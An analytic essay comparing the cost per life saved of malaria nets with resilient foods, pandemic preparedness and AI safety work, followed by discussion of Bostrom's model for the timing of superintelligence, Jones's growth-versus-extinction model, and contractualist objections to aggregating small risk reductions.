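The lowest estimates are for a less familiar measure, preparing to feed people after a global crop failure. The forum post *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?* presents a study of disasters that would cut world food production by about 10%, such as a large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war or extreme weather in several farming regions at once. The study puts the chance of such a disaster at about 1% a year and the expected death toll at about 500 million, mostly because the poor could not afford food. Countries could prepare by planning and by researching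 foods that do not depend on normal harvests. The study's highest cost estimate is $400 per life saved.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, give the full range as $0.20 to $400 per life saved. They also cite an estimate of $1 to $20,000 per American life saved by preparing for disasters that block the sun, such as a nuclear winter. Foods that could be produced in such a disaster include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

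By a rough calculation, the preparations could still save lives for less money than bed nets even if the estimate is far off. A 1% yearly chance of 500 million deaths comes to 100 million expected deaths over 20 years, which is about how long the authors expect the preparations to stay useful. The preparations would cost about $80 million. Bed nets save a life for $5,500, so the preparations would do better if they prevented one in every 7,000 of those deaths. If the danger is 100 times smaller, they would have to prevent one in 70.

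It is harder to establish whether the deaths would happen without the new foods. Denkenberger and his co-authors acknowledge that the world could make up a 10% shortfall by wasting less food and giving less of it to animals and biofuel plants. People would starve because prices rose, and one reader of the forum post suggested that donors could pay the difference for the poorest. The post's author agreed that this would be the best outcome. If governments and donors did this, the preparations would save far fewer lives. But it would be rash to count on such help, because prices rose sharply and malnutrition increased in 2008, when world production fell short by only about 1%.

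The researchers also have a stake in the answer, since some of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that would carry out the work. But an outside research group, CEARCH, rated part of this work about 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, or roughly $170 per life saved, according to a comment on *Introducing Impact List* (2026), which presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the lives their donations save. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues also favour spending more to address a related danger, the loss of electricity and industry, even if only the present generation counts.

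Emergency food may therefore be a better use of money than nets for a donor who counts only living people. But it needs perhaps $100 million, and in the researchers' own model the last dollar of that sum does only about a fifth as much good as the average dollar.

### What happens as more money arrives?

Donors usually fund the most promising work first, so later donations tend to achieve less. Someone who replied to Lifland expected this to make further donations against existential risk 10 to 100 times less effective than the first $1 billion. That would raise Lifland's figure for AI to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and the nets would probably save more lives for the same money. Lifland was less sure, because AI safety research was at such an early stage that it might not have any easy problems to solve first.

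Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that every doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent, so a dollar achieves a tenth as much after $30 billion as after $3 billion. For AI, they estimated what a dollar would achieve once $3 billion had been spent. They expected about 500 safety researchers to be working by the time dangerous systems arrive, and guessed that doubling the total amount of work would avert a further 3% of disasters.

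Both the money and the number of people have since grown. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people in the field, 600 of them technical. In the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, a supporter of ALLFED wrote that total spending on AI safety would clearly go far beyond $3 billion, especially counting the pay of safety staff at AI companies.

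That comment also compares two estimates of the cost of lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by one in a million. *Introducing Impact List* uses $1.2 million, and the median in the earlier research is $2.5 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the estimates imply costs of $150 and about $310 per life, respectively. Assuming that the cost per life rises in proportion to total spending, $310 at $3 billion becomes $3,100 at $30 billion, and passes the nets' $5,500 per life at about $53 billion.

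These figures favour AI safety, but they are weak evidence. The website's creator calls its estimates "very approximate" and relied heavily on language models to produce them. The median from the earlier research depends on the guess about doubling the work. *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* argues that nobody can estimate the effect of a donation to an AI safety group with anything like GiveWell's rigour, because the inputs are very uncertain and the result changes radically when they change. Disagreements in global health are small. Coefficient Giving, which also funds health programmes, found in 2022 that its cost-effectiveness estimates for the same grants were only 18% higher than GiveWell's.

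A donor who picks the cheapest option from a list of rough guesses is likely to pick one whose cost was underestimated. Reducing AI risk would still be cheaper than the nets if its true cost were 10 times the guess, but estimates of this kind have differed by a factor of 1,000.

### Who would be saved, and from what?

Lifland counts everyone alive today as a possible victim for the whole century. If the danger were the same every year, only about a third of it would fall within the average living person's remaining 32 years. That raises Lifland's $375 figure for AI to about $1,100 per life saved among people already alive. Nets also mostly save young children, who have nearly twice as many years left as the average person. Adjusting for this as well raises the figure to the equivalent of about $2,000, so nets would be the better buy if the returns to AI spending fell by another factor of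 three. If most of the danger from AI comes within the next few years, the first correction almost disappears.

Someone who counts only people alive today must apply the same rule to bed nets. Donations made now pay for nets within a year or two, so most of the children they protect have already been born. A donor who waits ten years will mostly protect children not yet born, who do not count on this view. This is a reason to give to health charities soon.

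The prospect of advanced AI might also affect what a net is worth. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cuts the value of a GiveWell donation to 74% of what it would otherwise be, mainly because AI that goes well could soon end malaria and save the same children anyway. That reason doesn't apply to a child who would otherwise die next year, and if AI later makes lives longer and better, saving this child is worth more. The discount makes sense only for donations whose benefits would come after the AI arrives.

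Another correction, counting smaller pandemics, strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. Better vaccines and safer laboratories would also prevent pandemics that kill thousands or millions, which are much more likely than one that kills everybody. A commenter on Lewis's post suggested that these benefits could make the work ten times as valuable, which would reduce Lewis's $4,000 per life-year to $400, about four times the cost of a year saved with nets. The correction matters less for AI if, as another forecaster argued in the discussion with Lifland, an AI disaster would kill either almost everyone or almost no one.

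### Does longtermism change the decision?

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree in practice. Most projects that longtermists fund aim to prevent disasters that could kill the donor and everyone they know in the next 10 to 30 years. He allowed a few exceptions, such as efforts to slightly speed up economic growth, which compounds over centuries, or to gradually improve a civilisation's values.

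Alexander had to invent a choice to make longtermists and people who count only the living disagree about nuclear war. One option was a 1% chance of saving 10 billion people from nuclear war, and the other was lifting 1 billion people out of poverty with certainty. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander pointed out that nobody can really lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

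Alexander then did a calculation like those above. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 living people's lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on existential risk would probably achieve much more than a one-in-a-million chance, so the choice between existential risk work and those charities would seldom be close.

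Lifland replied that this was far from obvious. At the same rate, $3 billion would buy a cut of 0.01 percentage points. A fund proposed by longtermists aimed to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for such a cut. Alexander's break-even price was only three times the top of that range, well within the margin of error. Lifland also found it suspicious that the same cause should be the best use of money whether or not future people count. He thought campaigners who leave out future people when recruiting others to work on these risks are not being fully honest about their reasons.

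With 8 billion people alive and malaria nets saving a life for every $5,500, the break-even price is now $44 million for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk. The AI estimates of $1.2 million and $2.5 million are far below that, which supports Alexander. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $80 million for the same cut, even on their better estimate, and its break-even price is lower because the catastrophe it prevents would kill 5 billion people rather than 8 billion. Whether a donor needs longtermism therefore depends on the project and on how much they trust a few guesses about AI research.

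Alexander's claim is also less true within the field than it first appears. Refuges that help a few survivors rebuild civilisation could be very valuable to a longtermist, but they save hardly any living people. Someone who counts only the living also has no special reason to prioritise preventing a pandemic that kills everyone over one that kills 99.99% of people, while a longtermist may see an enormous difference between them.

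In the discussion that followed, Alexander said that his own longtermism came down to a feeling that extinction would be worse than many billions of deaths. MacAskill, replying to Alexander, doubted that the two groups agree on what is best to do even now. He thought that any such agreement could easily end as the field receives more money or the evidence changes.

Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* claims only that curbing existential risk seems important even without any large philosophical ideas. The low cost of saving lives with bed nets doesn't count against that claim. Some donors will choose malaria charities out of fairness to the worst off, whatever the cost per life.

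### Giving money or choosing a career

The choice is different for someone who could work on these risks themselves. They would give up only the good they could have done in another job, including anything they would have donated from their pay, whereas a donor has to cover the full cost of the work.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, written by a first-year university student, estimates that a new AI safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. That estimate includes about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the figure falls to about $450,000 a year, which is still nine times as much as a donor giving $50,000 a year. This amounts to saving roughly 300 lives over the researcher's career, which the student expects to last less than four years before AI transforms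 the world.

The comparison is much closer for a donor. If it costs $200,000 a year to employ this researcher, paying for the whole career would save lives for about $2,400 each, which is only a little over twice as cost-effective as nets.

The student later admitted a serious mistake. The estimate uses a 0.75% risk of an AI catastrophe and attributes it to a group of forecasters who had said 25%. With the group's figure, the benefit would be about 33 times as large. The student now defends the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

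*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* considers a typical researcher who lowers existential risk by 31 in a million over a career. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone alive, this saves about 248,000 living people in expectation, roughly 800 times as many as the student's figures imply.

The result also depends on who would take the job otherwise. The student assumes that only 30% of a new researcher's output is additional, because somebody else would have produced the rest, and admits that this is a guess. According to the post, applications to a leading training programme are growing by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. The student takes this as evidence that good people are hard to replace, but having more applicants could equally make each of them easier to replace.

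Some research may even do harm. One reader thought that much past safety work had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another quoted the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, which give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if it does make one, a 30% chance of making things worse. If the harm is as large as the benefit would have been, the project's expected value is 60% lower than if it could only help. Giving to a malaria charity carries much less of this risk.

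## Does concern for living people favour slowing AI down or speeding it up?

Advanced AI may kill people who are alive today, but it may also cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them. Anyone who cares mainly about living people has to weigh that risk against that benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die fairly soon without it. He thinks Russian roulette is a poor comparison, because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

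Longtermists can justify waiting longer. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if all future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. Someone who counts only living people cannot justify delay this way, so the comparison with surgery is a natural starting point for them.

### How much risk is a longer life worth?

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average living person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

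(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the threshold falls to 33%.

These thresholds give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the middle of the three rates that Bostrom uses, the prospect of 40 more years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the prospect of 1,400 is worth only about 33. The threshold then drops from 97% to 44%, though it rises again if the longer lives are also better.

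| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years, as good as now | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 more years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 more years, as good as now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 more years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |

For someone who discounts at 3%, doubling the quality of a 60-year life does more to justify the risk than extending an ordinary life to 1,400 years.

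People may also care less about their 1,390th year than their 30th. Bostrom allows for this with a function from health economics, under which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. Without discounting, that lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%. The function may still favour taking too much risk. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. By his function, that bet isn't worth taking either, but it would be if the risk of death were 40% instead of 50%.

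### How long is it worth waiting?

Humanity could also launch superintelligence later, after researchers have made it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate m before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and at a much lower rate n after it (1/1,400). P(t) is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens after t years. The average person can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−mt</sup>) / m + e<sup>−mt</sup> × (1 − P(t)) / n

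more years. The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. If the risk shrinks at a steady rate r, life expectancy is highest when people wait until the risk has fallen to

(m − n) / (m + r)

Suppose launching AI now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. If the launch is delayed by a year, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before it happens. They lose a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has an 80% chance, so waiting lowers their chance of a long life by about 2 percentage points. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

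The table gives the best delay for other cases, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

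Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Discounting the future at 3% favours waiting longer. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again, because people who discount the future want the better life to start soon.

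However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of humanity. The 2.5% rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, since most people alive now will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, people facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait until it reaches about 6%, which takes 11 years instead of eight months. The wait is slightly shorter once we allow for today's population growing older. The correction is smaller for people who discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good. They should wait about two years instead of launching immediately.

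### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then divides the wait into two stages. The first lasts until someone can build AGI, and the second is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first examine the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months and 25% a year for the next year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

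On these figures, a pause of about 16 months nearly halves the risk, and waiting longer reduces it much less. If AGI were available today and progress then slowed to 5% a year, the best pause would be about 16 months for an initial risk of 20% or 50%. Someone who started from 50% would still launch with a 26% risk of extinction after that pause. For an initial risk of 80%, the best pause would be a little over six years.

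*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers what people should do if they could choose when AGI arrives. Suppose AGI would otherwise take ten years, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. For initial risks of 20% and 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for the same 16 months. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on research being much more productive once AGI exists, and the rates are illustrative guesses. It also requires developers to hold back a finished and very valuable system. Bostrom acknowledges that the pause could be dangerous, because systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. In his model, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause.

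A fixed pause is also cruder than a decision based on evidence. Bostrom models safety tests in which a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails 20% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. They help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails a test.

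### The old, the young and the badly off

The best date for launching superintelligence varies from person to person. If the risk from launching it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left about 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has reason to wait even longer, because their risk of dying in the next few years is already about as low as superintelligence could make it.

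People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom infers that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours launching sooner. One objection is that old people are not badly off, since they have already had long lives. Bostrom responds with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it.

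Bostrom takes more seriously the view that about 70 years is enough to make a life complete. On this view, the best date for superintelligence is much later, because old people have little left to gain and young people could lose most of a normal life. He suspects that the idea appeals to us because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value living for centuries more.

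For a partial altruist, the answer depends on whom they favour. Someone who cares most about a dying parent has reason to want AI sooner than someone who cares most about a healthy child.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom writes that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, the possible moral status of digital minds, and other matters he considers important but harder to analyse. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not defend its focus on existing people as the correct moral view. He sees that focus as one part of a more complicated view, and wanted to work out what that part implies.

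No one controls the date, either. Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. It might drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries. A ban could become permanent, or require an enforcement system that a government could later use for oppression. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when it ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are a few months at most. If American and Chinese projects were level, both could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

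He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but not to rule one out.

### Higher incomes justify much less risk than longer lives

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2024, asks how much extinction risk that would justify. His first model supposes that AI raises incomes by 10% for every year it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It is worth running as long as

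δ × v < g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans, Jones puts v at about 6 ($250,000 divided by $40,000). A 1% risk therefore costs as much as 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk costs 12%, so people should never turn the AI on.

As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and survival matters more, so v rises. They should turn the AI off when v reaches 10. If extra consumption loses value slowly, v takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

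In Jones's second model, there is a single risk at the start, and AI can also extend life. In the last column of the table, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and longer lives |
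|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a life. Longer life has no such limit in the model. Jones says a chance of dying and a lower death rate are "in the same units", so a lower death rate can directly make up for a chance of dying. At his 1% discount rate, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more, which alone justifies a 25% risk.

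Jones includes people born later, but this doesn't affect his thresholds, which depend on the discount rate minus the birth rate. He sets that difference at 1%, so someone who ignores future births and discounts at 1% a year would get the same thresholds.

If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. If γ is 2 or more, the case for speeding AI up depends on medical advances. Ord estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe once human-level AI exists. That risk would be far too high to accept for wealth alone, but acceptable for lives twice as long.

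### What does a pause achieve?

Jones notes that he left out delay and investment in safety. Houlden's (2024) *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary economic growth and the option of a pause to Jones's first model.

If the economy grows by 2% a year without advanced AI, people give up less by turning the AI off. If extra consumption loses value slowly and the risk is 1% a year, the best length of time to run the AI then drops from 37 years to 15.

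Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise, it does slight harm because it postpones the growth. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by about 3%.

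The post also calculates the best pause length if each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by 10% or 20%. In the published table, pausing is best in only a few cases, including one with a pause of 5 years and one with a pause of 13. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected results pausing is best in cases where the original results showed no pause. The published results therefore make pausing look worse than the model implies. They also leave out longer lives, which would make delay more harmful and safety more valuable.

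Houlden's most useful point is that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer. The risk falls during a delay only if somebody uses the time for safety research, although Houlden and Bostrom both assume in their models that it does fall.

### Delaying AI and making it safer are different policies

Safety research can lower the risk of catastrophe without delaying AI. If successful AI would let people live another 1,400 years, lowering that risk by one percentage point adds 14 expected years to each person's life, compared with 0.4 years if they would live only another 40. Measured in years, the longer lifespan makes safety 35 times as valuable.

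The same prospect makes delay harder to justify. Without life extension, people who wait a year to launch superintelligence live through that year and lose nothing. With life extension and a 20% risk, each person loses about 27 expected years of life from a year's delay at Bostrom's death rate, or about 8 at the actual one. The delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 2 percentage points at his death rate, or a little over half a point at the actual one.

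Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions should therefore be wary of a long pause that achieves little, but should want far more safety research than someone who expects lives of ordinary length. Cost-benefit estimates based on today's value of a statistical life leave out most of this gain, but we can't correct them by multiplying by 35, because people's incomes limit what they can pay and discounting makes the later centuries worth much less.

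Counting the extra centuries hardly changes the comparison between AI safety and malaria nets, because a child saved from malaria this year could gain them too, as could people saved from nuclear wars and pandemics. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the danger of such disasters is another reason not to wait too long for AI. He thinks concern for the living would favour a much slower and more cautious approach if people could become safe from these disasters and from ordinary causes of death.

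In practice the two policies overlap, because some research may be possible only during a pause, when developers can study a finished system before they release it. A short pause then serves the same purpose as safety spending, but uses time instead of money. A law that slows AI without improving safety, such as a tax on data centres, has the drawbacks of delay and little of the benefit.

### Would AI really extend life so far?

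Nobody has yet shown that any treatment can stop human ageing. But without discounting, launching can be justified even if life extension is unlikely. If success gives people a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60, they get 194 years on average, and the threshold is 79%. Discounting at 3% lowers the threshold to 19%. Doubts about life extension therefore matter most to people who care less about the distant future.

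There may also be other ways to live longer, and Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would change his results. If people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive then. In one of his scenarios, the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists. For an initial risk of 50%, the best pause then grows from 16 months to more than six years, or to 15 years if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

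Replying to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that better medicine against ageing and better cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would both be good reasons to wait longer for AI. He pointed out that progress against ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He doesn't say how likely a breakthrough is, although much of the case for hurrying depends on there not being one. AI systems short of superintelligence might speed up the medical research, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible. Governments also have a reason to fund research on ageing now, because each success would reduce what living people lose by waiting for AI.

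Another reader objected that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, a small group might use a superintelligent AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The simple threshold counts a failed launch as zero years of life, but it could mean centuries of misery. If every failure led to 1,400 years as bad as a successful future would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Few failures would be that bad, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that failure means a quick death.

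### Do people want this bargain?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for measuring well-being instead of asking what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, but his claim is plausible. Bostrom notes that people can be mistaken about their own interests. Häggström thinks overriding their wishes for this reason would be an extreme form of paternalism, since it could get everyone killed.

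Many people also want their children to grow up. Bostrom replies that grandparents may want to delay AI for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want to speed it up for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so the two wishes roughly cancel out.

The wish for humanity to continue favours delay, and it has no obvious counterpart favouring speed. Bostrom set it aside for possible later work, but even a mild wish could change the best launch date. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula implies waiting about nine years, when the risk would be 19%. Waiting 20 years would lower people's life expectancy by about a tenth but cut the risk to 6%. Someone who cares mostly about living people, and only a little about whether anyone comes after them, could reasonably prefer the longer wait.

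Häggström's most serious complaint is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not address consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom can disown the conclusion as a mere calculation while company leaders use it to justify racing ahead. In a discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote it that way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

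On consent, he told the same reader that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help them make it. We can work out how a launch would affect people without settling who should decide. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is not fully legitimate, so people need to know which way to push.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result without asking the people affected. The comparison with surgery also fails here, because one heart patient can choose the operation and another can refuse it without either endangering the other. A launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including the 20-year-old who had good reason to wait.

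## Does the case hold if each person must be able to accept the decision?

Much of the case so far depends on adding up small benefits to very large numbers of people. By the website Impact List's estimate, a $5,000 donation to AI safety lowers each living person's risk of death by about 1 in 240 million, which comes to 33 lives saved in expectation across 8 billion people. Contractualists would not accept this total as a justification, because they want the decision justified to each person individually. Each person gets a benefit too small to notice, while a child who goes without a mosquito net because the money went elsewhere loses much more.

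### Why contractualists don't add up small claims

The best-known version of contractualism comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* retells one of his examples. A technician in a television transmitter room is getting very painful electric shocks from exposed wires. Someone can free him by switching off the equipment, but that would interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes. If enough people are watching, their combined disappointment might be worse than his pain. Scanlon thinks someone should help him anyway, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

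Two rules produce this result. Each person may object to a decision only because of what it does to them, and people may not combine their objections into a bigger one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives one reason for the second rule: nobody feels the viewers' combined disappointment.

The number of people can still matter when their claims are equally strong. If a rescuer can save either one person or two others, Scanlon would save the two, because otherwise the extra person could complain that their presence had made no difference. Some philosophers also let weaker claims add up to outweigh a stronger one if they are close enough to it in seriousness, which they call partial aggregation. On this view, saving enough people from paraplegia can outweigh saving one person from death, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

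### Judging a claim by the risk or by the harm

When nobody knows who will suffer, contractualists have to decide what a person's claim is based on. An ex ante view bases it on the risk each person faces beforehand, while an ex post view bases it on the harm that results, whoever suffers it.

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* gives an example in which exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, and nobody can tell which. A pill would protect them all but make them all feel sick, and each of them would rather accept a one-in-a-million risk of death than feel sick. The ex ante view therefore rejects the pill, since everyone has a reason to object to it. But the ex post view requires it, because one person will die without it, and that person's claim is far stronger than anyone's claim to avoid feeling sick.

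### The argument for bed nets

Rethink Priorities uses the ex ante view to argue that contractualist donors should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes mosquito nets, to work on preventing extinction. The argument has three steps:

1. Preventing grave harm to a few people takes priority over preventing tiny harms to any number of others.
2. In the same way, a large cut in a few people's risk of death takes priority over tiny cuts in many people's risk.
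3. Nets make a real difference to some children's risk, whereas a donation against extinction makes a tiny difference to everybody's.

The claim about risk is the most controversial. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either her risk or theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, and helping Amy would save half a life. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably wins, because it is 50 times as strong as anyone else's.

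Future people's claims are even weaker on this argument. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so any particular child is extremely unlikely to exist, even if we know who the parents will be. Because of this low probability, a contractualist can give possible people full moral status and still owe each of them almost nothing.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI could be an exception. AI safety beats nets even for a contractualist if AI is likely enough to kill people who are alive now and a donor can reduce that risk by enough. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people should believe both conditions hold. It makes a similar allowance for fates far worse than death, such as decades of torture, where a very small cut in risk might support a strong claim. It argues only that if donors have a duty to give, that duty favours nets, and it leaves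 open whether they have one.

### Curran's argument against longtermism

Someone who prefers the ex post view could reject all this, but Curran argues that that view leads to nearly the same conclusion. In her main example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country, so it would save 50 lives in expectation. On the ex ante view, the patients clearly have the stronger claims.

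Ex post, the ten patients' claims outweigh those of the people the research might save, even though it would save 50 people in expectation. The catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which Arthur saves 50 people. Instead, 100 million people have a claim to the research, and Curran discounts each claim by 99.99995% because the research has only one chance in 2 million of making a difference. Each patient's claim is almost undiscounted, so it outweighs any one of the 100 million. If each person's risk were independent, the research would save about 50 people, and their claims would outweigh the ten patients'.

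Curran thinks partial aggregation gives the same answer. She suggests that a weak claim can count against a strong one only if the person with the weak claim could permissibly protect their own interest and let the other person suffer. A man who sees a child choking across the road should go and help, even if there is a tiny risk that a car will kill him. That risk wouldn't justify letting the child die, so on her view such risks can't add up to outweigh near-certain deaths. She concludes that funding the research would be wrong, not just that it isn't required.

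Unlike Rethink Priorities, Curran assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as living ones. She objects to longtermism because there is so little we can confidently do for any one of them.

She therefore advises contractualists who care about the far future to look for benefits that are nearly certain, such as money left in trust. They could also fund research, health and literacy to speed up progress. But as Curran points out, bringing progress forward by five years might improve each later life only slightly, and a slight benefit supports only a weak claim. The ex post view leaves more room for long-term projects, provided they greatly change the odds of a harm or benefit.

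### How do the real numbers compare?

Arthur's research would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 2 million. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower it by about 1 in 1,800, more than a thousand times as much, so her example doesn't settle whether a government should buy the package.

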